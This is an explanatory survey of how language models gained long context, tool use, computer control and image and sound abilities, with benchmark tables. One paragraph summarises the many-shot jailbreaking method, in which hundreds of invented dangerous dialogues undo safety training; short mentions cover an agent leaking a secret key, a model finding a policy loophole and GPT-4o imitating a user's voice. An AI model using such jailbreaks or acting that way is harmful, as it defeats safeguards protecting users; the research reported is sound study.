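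Epoch used the easy form of MRCR, which has two similar passages. On the version with eight, even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 per cent only up to 8,000 tokens.

### The results of 2026

In the eight-passage form, a user might ask for a poem on the same subject eight times in one conversation, and the model later has to reproduce the fourth poem. This requires the model to tell near-identical requests apart and track their order. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the correct passage.

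A second test, GraphWalks, requires reasoning over the whole input. As Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the tester fills the context window with a network of points named with random codes and connected by arrows. In the harder task, the model has to list every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point, following arrows scattered through the text. The score, F1, combines the share of listed points that are correct with the share of correct points that the model lists.

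The scores below are for inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens on the first test and up to about a million on the second. The first three models' scores come from Anthropic's system card, and those for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The other scores are second-hand. hugobowne's *Section 6* copies Anthropic's GraphWalks results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, and Agentpedia copies those for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. GPT-5.4's score on the first test comes from AI Insight Log, and the Muse Spark score comes from AnotherWrapper's ranking page *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*.

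| Model | Eight similar passages | GraphWalks, harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 21.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | – |

This is the best evidence that usable long context arrived abruptly. Anthropic called the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 "a qualitative shift", and all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it, because this test gives partial credit. But Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models, so some of the difference may come from size. Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher at a million tokens than at 256,000, where it scored 10.8, which suggests that it was failing the task at any length. The next Opus model, released in April 2026, got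 worse at finding several facts in a long text, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

Other companies reached similar scores within about seven months. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems of long context. That seems fair for retrieval, though OpenAI ran the test itself, and developers can generate unlimited practice material for a task this regular.

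Models can now find almost anything in a very long input, but results on GraphWalks show that they make more mistakes when they have to combine many parts of it. When Opus 4.6 came out, it scored 78 on the retrieval test and about half that on GraphWalks' harder reasoning task at the same length. Mythos 5, a later model, still did worse on the harder task with longer inputs, scoring 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On the easier task of finding every point with an arrow to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million.

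### Learning inside the window

Longer windows also let a model learn more in a session. GPT-3's window had room for a few dozen short examples. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands, a method they called many-shot in-context learning. The model improved at translation, summarising, mathematics and other tasks, and in some cases did about as well as when it was fine-tuned on the same examples.

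With enough examples, the model could even learn rules that contradicted its training. When the researchers swapped the labels in a sentiment test, so that good news counted as negative, the model needed many examples, not just a few, to follow the new labels. On reasoning problems, the researchers could replace human solutions with the model's own, keeping only those with correct final answers, as in STaR.

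Anthropic found that the same effect could undo safety training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) filled the context window with invented conversations in which an assistant answered dangerous questions. Five such conversations had no effect, but with 256 the model consistently answered the real dangerous question that followed.

The most striking case is Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues turned a linguist's field work into a test. A model gets a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, then must translate new sentences. One of the researchers, who had never studied Kalamang, learned it from the same material to provide a human score. The best model of 2023 could take in only part of the book. It scored 45.8 from English into Kalamang, against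 57.0 for the human, on a measure of overlap with the correct translation.

Gemini 1.5 Pro could read all the Kalamang material at once, about 250,000 tokens. Google reported in 2024 that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner, but did worse than the learner from Kalamang into English. The model had apparently learned a language from a textbook included in a single prompt.

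Aycock and colleagues tested that reading later in 2024 by separating the book's grammatical explanations from its example sentences. Almost all of the benefit came from the examples. A small translation program fine-tuned on the same sentences did about as well as a large model given the book. The Kalamang results therefore show that a model can learn a great deal from new examples in its input, but they give little evidence that it can study an explanation and apply it. The human baseline also comes from a single person.

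### When long context arrived

Million-token context windows reached the public within months of their first demonstration. Google's report of February 2024 showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro could almost always find a single fact hidden in up to ten million tokens, and the public could use a million-token version that spring. Epoch AI notes that Google held back the ten-million-token version because it cost too much to run. Models became reliable at using million-token contexts about two years later, judging by retrieval scores from 2026.

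The Kalamang result is the clearest case of a model matching a named human baseline, though only in one direction of translation. Neither of the 2026 tests has a comparable human baseline. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 80 hours to read, and nobody could then recite the fourth of eight similar poems from memory. People manage long projects by remembering what matters and looking up the rest, which these tests do not measure.

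Models can still fail in long tasks. Epoch AI described in 2025 how models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. It also described how users start new chats because a model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes. By Epoch's estimate, a million tokens holds only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots at two frames per second.

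## How did language models learn to use tools?

A language model can use tools to look up facts with a search engine, do arithmetic with a calculator and check code by running it. The model produces only tokens, so it uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. An ordinary program detects the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads the result before it continues. The 2017 LSTM that left its arithmetic to another program already worked this way. Since then, developers have given models many more tools and found better ways to teach them when to use one.

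### Searching, calculating and acting

In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model read part of a page and wrote one command, such as searching for a phrase, following a link or saving a quotation. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on the quotations. OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task. A second model, trained on human preferences, then chose the best of 64 answers. In 56 per cent of comparisons, human judges preferred the chosen answers to the ones people had written.

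Two methods from late 2022 got models to use tools through prompting alone. Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave a model worked examples whose reasoning steps were lines of Python. The model then wrote a program for each new problem, and a computer ran it. This raised the score of OpenAI's Codex on GSM8K from 65.6 to 72.0 per cent. When the researchers put much larger numbers in the problems, the score fell to little more than 20 per cent with ordinary reasoning steps but stayed above 60 per cent with programs. This showed that the model could set up most of the problems but made mistakes when it did the arithmetic itself.

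ReAct, a method from Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google, alternates reasoning with action. To find out which of two magazines is older, the model writes that it should look up the first, searches Wikipedia, reads the passage it finds, notes the date and decides to look up the second. On questions that need facts from two articles, PaLM answered 27.4 per cent correctly with ReAct and 29.4 per cent with chain of thought alone. Combining the two methods gave the best result, 35.1 per cent. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts caused 56 per cent of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct, but ReAct often got stuck repeating a step.

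Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, let a model work out for itself where a tool would help. Take the sentence "Of 1,400 patients, 400 (29 per cent) recovered." The model proposes a calculator call, 400/1400, just before "29", and the training program runs it and gets 0.29. The program then computes the penalty on the tokens that follow, once with the call and its result in the text (*L*₁) and once without the result (*L*₀, the lower of the penalties with no call and with an unanswered call). It keeps the example only if

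*L*₀ − *L*₁ ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. The developers then fine-tune the model on the calls that passed. A model with 6.7 billion weights scored 40.4 per cent on a set of simple word problems this way, against 14.0 for GPT-3, which was 26 times its size. But it learned each call separately, so it could not feed the result of one tool into another.

### Plugins, function calls and AutoGPT

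Perplexity and Microsoft released search chatbots to the public between December 2022 and February 2023. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and opened them to paying subscribers in May. With plugins, the chatbot could search the web and use outside services such as travel sites. In June OpenAI added function calling, which let developers connect a model to their own software.

The developer describes each function to the model, including its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella to Lisbon on Saturday, the model can write:

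`{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon", "day": "Saturday"}}`

The developer's program looks up the forecast and adds the result to the model's input:

`{"rain_chance": 0.8, "high_c": 16}`

The model then tells the user to take one. OpenAI had fine-tuned its models to recognise when a function would help and to write the request in the correct format, but a correctly formatted request can still name the wrong city.

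AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user set a goal, and the model split it into tasks, searched the web, wrote files and chose each next step. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, but users found that it repeated steps, drifted from the goal and ran up bills. Later that year, Mialon and colleagues tested it on GAIA, a set of research questions at three levels of difficulty. AutoGPT correctly answered 14.4 per cent of the easiest questions but only 0.4 per cent of those at the middle level, where GPT-4 without tools got 2.6 per cent. Tools and a loop were not enough because the model made too many mistakes and rarely recovered from them.

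### Screens, a common standard and training

Function calls work only with software that has an interface for other programs, and plenty of office software has none. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer much as a person does. A program takes a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as typing text or clicking at particular coordinates. The program then performs the action and takes another screenshot. The model has to know both what to click and exactly where it is. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, an early system for smartphones, which could identify the right button and still narrowly miss it. Google at first offered computer use only in a separate model, but by June 2026 it had built it into its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google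 bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

A month after its computer-use release, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools. Ten AI applications and twenty services might need 200 separate connectors, one for each pair, but with a common format they need only 30, one for each application and service. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025. It made tools easier to connect, but models did not automatically use them well. On the *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025), where models can either click or call tools through the protocol, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 35.3 per cent of tasks within 15 steps.

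Training made a larger difference. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a version of its o3 model trained with reinforcement learning to browse the web. The o3 and o4-mini models that followed in April could call tools during a chain of thought. Because the reward depends on the result, reinforcement learning also teaches a model when a tool is worth using.

BrowseComp, an OpenAI test from the same month, gives an idea of how much each part contributed. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. GPT-4o scored 0.6 per cent without a browser and 1.9 per cent with one. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9 per cent without a browser, and deep research scored 51.5 per cent. People solved about 29 per cent and gave up on the rest, usually after two hours. These results are the strongest evidence of an abrupt advance in tool use, but OpenAI had trained deep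 research on tasks of this kind, so the jump may be smaller on other tasks.

### Four tests from launch to 2026

Four benchmarks cover most of this history. Each GAIA question has one short answer, but finding it takes several steps of searching and reading files. SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real Python project and a bug report, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model's change fixes the bug. OSWorld, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet, and a script checks the final state of the machine. In tau-bench, from the customer service company Sierra, a second model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the tested model has to follow the shop's written policy while it changes orders in a database. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

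| Test | Best score at launch | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15 (GPT-4 with plugins, November 2023) | 75 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, late 2025) | 92 |
| SWE-bench | 2 (Claude 2, October 2023) | 95 (Claude Fable 5, 2026, Verified subset) | – |
| OSWorld | 12 (GPT-4V, April 2024) | 86 (Claude Fable 5, August 2026, Verified version) | 72 |
| tau-bench, retail | 61 (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 92 (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, revised version) | – |

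*Claude Opus 4.8*, from gentic.news, puts Opus 4.8 at 88.6 per cent on SWE-bench, 6.4 points behind Fable 5, which implies a score of 95.0 per cent for Fable 5. The later OSWorld score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which also lists a specialised agent with a higher score of 90.2 per cent.

Researchers later found faults in most of these tests. In 2024 OpenAI had people check SWE-bench, discarded a large share of the problems as unfair or unclear, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited 138 of the 500, mostly ones that models kept failing, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also been trained on some of the problems. A score of 95 per cent is therefore hard to explain by skill alone, and OpenAI concluded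 that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

OSWorld had similar problems. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about a tenth of its tasks contained serious errors and that a model could do about 15 per cent of them by typing commands, without using the graphical interface. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) described XLANG Lab's corrections to many of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on tau-bench's airline tasks, because the right response to many requests is to leave the database unchanged. The test could also mark good answers wrong. In a revised version, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules forbade changing a basic economy flight but allowed the customer to upgrade and then change it. The grader accepted only a refusal, so it marked this answer wrong.

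### Succeeding every time

A shop that lets a model handle refunds needs it to get the same request right every day. Tau-bench therefore includes a measure called pass^*k*, the probability that a model succeeds on a task in all of *k* independent attempts. It is a stricter counterpart to pass@*k*, which requires only one success. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

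pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. A model that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75 per cent, but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or 54 per cent. The benchmark averages this over all tasks.

GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but fewer than 25 per cent on all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, the second figure would have been only about 2 per cent (0.61^8). The model handled some requests nearly every time and others only occasionally, so an employer who knew which were which could already have used it for the requests it handled reliably.

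A more recent result comes from a different kind of work, spreadsheet analysis. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model equally reliable on every question would need to be right 91 per cent of the time to reach that figure. Reliability has improved a good deal, but the best new model still fails at least once in five tries on more than a third of the questions.

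### Longer work on a computer

OSWorld's tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, replaces them with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an agent (a model that acts through tools) has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guide, collect receipts from an email account and charges from a bank's website, find employee details in an old report, and adjust the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, who is simulated by another model.

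The grader checks an average of 27 points in each finished workflow. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6 per cent of the workflows with an average partial score of 54.8 per cent. It must have finished some workflows cleanly and gone badly wrong in others, because if it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 0.548, it would have completed a workflow with 27 checkpoints less than once in ten million tries.

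The length of the workflows was part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Yuan and colleagues found that agents clicked and coded well enough but dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. The agents spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed and leaked a secret key in one of the project's files.

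Scores have risen quickly since then, though by an uncertain amount. In November 2026 *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, listed completion rates of both 44.3 and 31.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5 at the same setting. Steel.dev attributes the lower figure to Snorkel's own run. It also warns that the tasks and grading changed in August, so scores from before and after are not comparable. On the August version, Anthropic reported 39.6 per cent for Opus 5 and 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Vellum. The best completion rate rose by half within five months if we use the lowest figure for Opus 5, and more than doubled if we use the highest. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

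### Why coding advanced faster than computer use

Models learned to program before they learned to use a computer, although most office workers can use one and few can program. Claude models passed 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, in November 2025 and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, in May 2026. The half-year lag understates the gap because SWE-bench tasks are longer, and many would take an engineer between 15 minutes and an hour. METR estimated in July 2025 that models' 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for coding and reasoning, but growing at a similar rate.

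In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel says people underrate one reason computer use has lagged. He thinks tasks need to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run a huge number of attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each have their own copy of a software project with a missing feature, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular sites, but this has taken a lot of labour so far, and Patel expects rapid progress once models can write the copies themselves. He accepts that models also see too little good visual material in training and that video fills the context window quickly. He rules out a lack of checkable answers, since computer tasks are easy to check (an order has either gone through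 or it hasn't).

Identical starting points matter because training like DeepSeek's compares attempts at the same question. If a shop sells out of an item between the third and fourth attempts, the comparison partly rewards luck. Models also need very many attempts because they learn so little from each one, which Patel regards as the underlying problem.

Benchmark builders have run into the same obstacle. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, because network changes can stop those tasks from loading. For OSWorld 2.0, the lab built its own versions of 31 websites, partly because live sites can change their layouts and block automated visitors. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* (2025) describes other collections of replica websites, including copies of Amazon and DoorDash.

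The latest scores fit Patel's argument but do not confirm it. Computer use has improved fast on tests that run on copied websites and resettable machines, as he would predict. But general improvements in the models would produce the same rise, and developers don't publish how much of their training uses copied websites. Progress in coding also improves computer use, because agents do some of their computer work by writing code. On OSWorld 2.0, 78 per cent of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and direct calls to other programs.

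Newer tests differ too much in difficulty for their scores to show whether models are better at coding or at business workflows. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, and 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But on SWE-bench CLI, another coding test, the best score Snorkel AI lists is 16.6 per cent.

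The failures on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that copied websites will not be enough. An agent that forgets a constraint or skips a check will also spoil a long programming job, even though every attempt at the job can start from an identical copy. Long tasks are also expensive to repeat. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in its best run on OSWorld 2.0. At that price, the roughly 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from would cost about $380 million. A developer pays less than its customers do and could train with a cheaper model, but long tasks would still cost enough to make short coding tasks the natural place to start.

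Patel's argument is most persuasive for work that nobody can copy at all. A company that wants to train a model to build a business, win a court case or run an election campaign may wait months for one result, and it can't repeat the attempt a thousand times under the same conditions to find out which decision mattered. He concludes that models will have to learn much more from each real experience to master such work.

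### When tool use arrived

Researchers had the idea of giving models tools years before it became useful. By 2017, a neural network was passing arithmetic to another program, and in 2021 WebGPT showed that a large language model could choose a sequence of actions with a general tool. The public could use search chatbots about a year later and a wider range of tools from spring 2023. Long searches worked poorly until developers trained models on them in 2025.

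OSWorld provides the clearest date for when models passed a human baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7 per cent in February 2026, just above the human score of 72.4, and GPT-5.4 reached 75 per cent in March (Future Humanism, 2026). The human score came from computer science students who were mostly new to the software and who worked on the original tasks, before XLANG Lab corrected them. People are still well ahead on longer work. Two annotators completed each OSWorld 2.0 workflow while Yuan and colleagues were building the test, and no model has yet completed half of the workflows.

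Agents are weakest when a task runs for hours, when the situation changes while they work, and when they have to succeed every time. They also perform worse on some kinds of device than on others. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a November 2026 test, OS-Omni, that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The test showed large gaps between agents and people in long tasks and in how well skills held up across platforms.

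## How did language models come to handle images and sound?

Agents that work from screenshots need a model that can take in images, but GPT-3 could take in only text. A transformer turns each token of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its layers work on these vectors. It can also process a picture or a recording if another network, called an encoder, turns the input into vectors that those layers can use. Between 2021 and 2025, developers worked out how to do this for each kind of input, and how to make models produce speech and pictures as well as text.

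### Matching pictures with captions

Vision networks used to learn from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used captions from the web instead. Their system, OpenAI's CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text. In training it receives a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions and has to work out which belong together. If *u*ᵢ is the vector for image *i* and *v*ⱼ the vector for caption *j*, both scaled to length one, the probability it gives to the right caption for image *i* is

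*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ·*v*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ/*τ*),

where *τ* is a number learned in training that sets how sharply the model prefers the best match. The penalty is −log *p*ᵢ, plus the same penalty for choosing the right image for each caption. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, a random guess is almost never right.

After training, CLIP can sort photographs into categories it was never trained on by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On ImageNet, a standard recognition test with 1,000 categories, it chose the correct category about 76 per cent of the time without using any of the test's 1.28 million labelled training images. A 2017 attempt at the same task had reached 11.5 per cent.

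CLIP built on research dating back to 1999 that trained models on images paired with text. The most similar recent models had used 100,000 to 200,000 images, while OpenAI used 400 million. OpenAI also found a more efficient training task. It first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but that model learned about 12 times more slowly than one trained to match whole captions to images. Across eight CLIP models of increasing size, performance rose smoothly with training compute. But CLIP could only score how well an image and a text matched, so it could not write a caption or answer an open question.

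### Connecting an encoder to a language model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, joined an encoder trained in much the same way to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They froze both, so that training left their weights unchanged, and trained only new parts between them. One part condenses each image or video clip into 64 vectors. The others are extra layers inside the language model that let the text attend to those vectors. In simplified form, a new layer changes a text vector *x* to

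*x* + tanh(*α*) · *f*(*x*, image),

where *α* starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers do nothing at first, and the system begins as the original language model. Training then increases their influence. Freezing the old weights protected what the language model already knew, which is one way around catastrophic forgetting.

Flamingo scored 63.1 per cent with four examples on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The best earlier system that learned from a handful of examples had scored 38.2 per cent, while a specialised model trained on 444,000 examples scored 80.2. Flamingo could also process short videos at one frame per second. It could not process sound, it replied only in text, and DeepMind never released it to the public.

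OpenAI showed GPT-4 answering questions about images in March 2023 but held the feature back while it tested risks such as identifying people from their faces. Microsoft's Bing chatbot offered the feature in July, and ChatGPT followed in September. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design. Besides text, GPT-4 accepted only still images. When ChatGPT began generating images that October, GPT-4 wrote a description and passed it to a separate image generator, DALL-E 3.

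### One model for text, pictures and speech

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini, which it had trained on text, images, audio and video from the start instead of attaching an encoder to a finished language model. The released version replied only in text. A promotional video appeared to show Gemini talking with a person about a drawing in real time, but Google later acknowledged that it had used still frames and typed prompts.

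ChatGPT could already hold a spoken conversation by then, using three models in a row. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. GPT-4 received only the transcript, which left out tone of voice, background noise and who was speaking. The average delay was 5.4 seconds. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, took in and produced speech itself and replied in about a third of a second on average. Most subscribers didn't get the new voice feature until September. In testing, the model had occasionally started imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI added a check to block this.

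OpenAI also said in May 2024 that GPT-4o could produce images, but it did not release this feature until March 2025, the same month that Google opened a similar one in Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers. Such a model generates tokens that stand for parts of a picture, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Because the same model processes the whole conversation, it can revise a picture on request and spell the words in it far better than earlier generators could. OpenAI warned that GPT-4o might still make mistakes when a picture needed more than 10 to 20 distinct items, such as a full periodic table. The first DALL-E, a smaller relative of GPT-3 from January 2021, had already used the same idea, predicting image tokens from a caption.

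### Passing the students' scores

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is the best record of how well models answer expert questions about pictures. It contains 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, chemical structures and sheet music. Ninety final-year students, three per subject, answered 900 of the questions with their textbooks open. The weakest students averaged 76.2 per cent, the middle ones 82.6 and the best 88.6.

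At the launch, GPT-4 scored 56 per cent and Gemini Ultra 59, so training on mixed inputs from the start had brought no obvious leap. OpenAI later reported 69 per cent for GPT-4o, 78 for o1 in September 2024 and 83 for o3 in April 2025. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, quote 92.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, which they did not measure themselves. None of these steps was much more than ten points. On these scores, models passed the weakest students in 2024, the middle ones about seven months later and probably the best by the end of 2025.

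MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning as well as sight. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4's errors and attributed 35 per cent to misperceiving the image, 29 per cent to missing knowledge and 26 per cent to bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model scored 42.9 per cent without seeing the images. Random guessing gets about 24 per cent, so the model may have answered about a quarter of the questions from the text alone and guessed the rest ((0.429 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.25).

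### Failing at simple sight

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions that need no knowledge, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The researchers looked for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically but a vision network trained without text encodes very differently, then wrote questions about the differences. Their test, MMVP, has 150 pairs, and a model must answer correctly for both images in a pair. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-4 scored more than 50 percentage points lower, and most of the other models did worse than guessing. Larger versions of CLIP clearly improved on only two of the nine kinds of detail tested. CLIP probably misses these details because few captions mention things like which way a dog faces, so it can match images to captions well without encoding them.

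*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used even simpler pictures. Models had to say whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross or which letter in a word is circled. The best of four leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8 per cent, and the average was 58. The researchers expected people to score 100 but did not test any. Models trained to reason at length did no better than ordinary ones, although such training had helped on MMMU.

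The two groups disagree about the cause. Tong and colleagues blamed the encoder for losing the detail. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output in two small open models, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate on two of their tasks. In those cases the encoder had kept the detail and the language model had failed to use it. Both faults probably exist, since the two groups used different tasks.

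*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes MMVP as largely saturated, meaning that leading models now get most of it right. But newer tests have exposed new failures. BabyVision, from January 2026, has 388 questions in 22 types, many taken from children's puzzles such as mazes, finding the odd one out and counting stacked blocks. Adults scored 94.1 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 49.7, GPT-5.2 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2. On a sample of 20 questions, most models did worse than three-year-olds, while Gemini did better than three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. The sample was small, and the children all came from one school.

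In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched lines where two crossed, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues argue that models lose fine detail because they reason about shapes through verbal descriptions, whereas a person follows the line by eye.

Scores have risen since. LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, an unverified leaderboard, lists 68.5 per cent for Kimi K2.6. In *ResVision* (2026), four models averaged 44 per cent when they answered directly and 72 per cent with a method that resizes each image and inspects it more closely. Part of the weakness therefore seems to lie in how the image reaches the model. The method helped least with following lines and paths, raising accuracy only from 40 to 51 per cent.

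The lowest scores come from ActiveVision, the test in "An Exam for Active Observers", which has 85 questions that nobody could answer at a glance. For instance, a model may have to trace a rope through its crossings and list the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the gap, since one wrong label makes the whole list count as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues let coding agents write their own image-analysis programs, accuracy rose to between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent, but the agents often did not detect errors in the programs' analysis of the picture.

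All these tests target weaknesses, so they cannot show how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes that PerceptionBench, another such test, takes its categories from the ways models failed on earlier tests. On PerceptionBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4 per cent for counting and 55.5 per cent for judging depth, according to leaderboard figures in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). Basic perception has still improved a great deal. On the test in *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 12.6 per cent and the leading model scores 70.1 per cent.

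### Experts and beginners in the same model

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested GPT-6 Astra and five competing models on 55 benchmarks and grouped the results by ability. The table gives percentages for some of the abilities that have a human score.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of five rivals | People |
|---|---|---|---|
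| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Science questions with pictures | 86.8 | 82.3 | 88.6 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |

Astra beats the human score by 14 points on mathematics with pictures and trails it by 11 on counting. The human scores come from different groups on different tests, so small gaps mean little, but the pattern matches the older results, with models doing best where knowledge and reasoning can make up for imperfect vision. Astra's lead over its rivals in telling similar things apart suggests that this weakness is shrinking too.

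Models are also imprecise when they draw. When asked to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, Astra and its image generator turned four pins into five. Across several such repair tasks, their output had roughly 20 times the squared error per pixel of a specialist program's output, measured against the original (a gap of 13 decibels). Chen and colleagues also asked image generators to draw their answers to puzzles. The best solved 18.3 per cent of the puzzles and none of the mazes.

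### Five abilities on five schedules

The table compares the dates of early demonstrations with the dates when people could use each ability. ChatGPT first offered some of these abilities by passing text to or from a separate model.

| Ability | Early demonstration | ChatGPT, with a separate model | Public, within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading images | Flamingo, April 2022 | – | GPT-4 in Bing, July 2023 |
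| Following video | Flamingo, April 2022 | – | Gemini 1.5 Pro, spring 2024 |
| Hearing | Google's AudioPaLM, June 2023 | September 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, spring 2024 |
| Speaking | AudioPaLM, June 2023 | September 2023 | GPT-4o, September 2024 |
| Drawing | DALL-E, January 2021 | October 2023 | GPT-4o, March 2025 |

Researchers demonstrated drawing first, but it was the last of the five abilities to reach the public in a general model. All five depend on turning everything into vectors or tokens that a transformer can process. Each took separate work because sound and pictures need different encoders, and speaking and drawing also need decoders and training in what to produce. Image input was easier to add because the model could keep predicting text.

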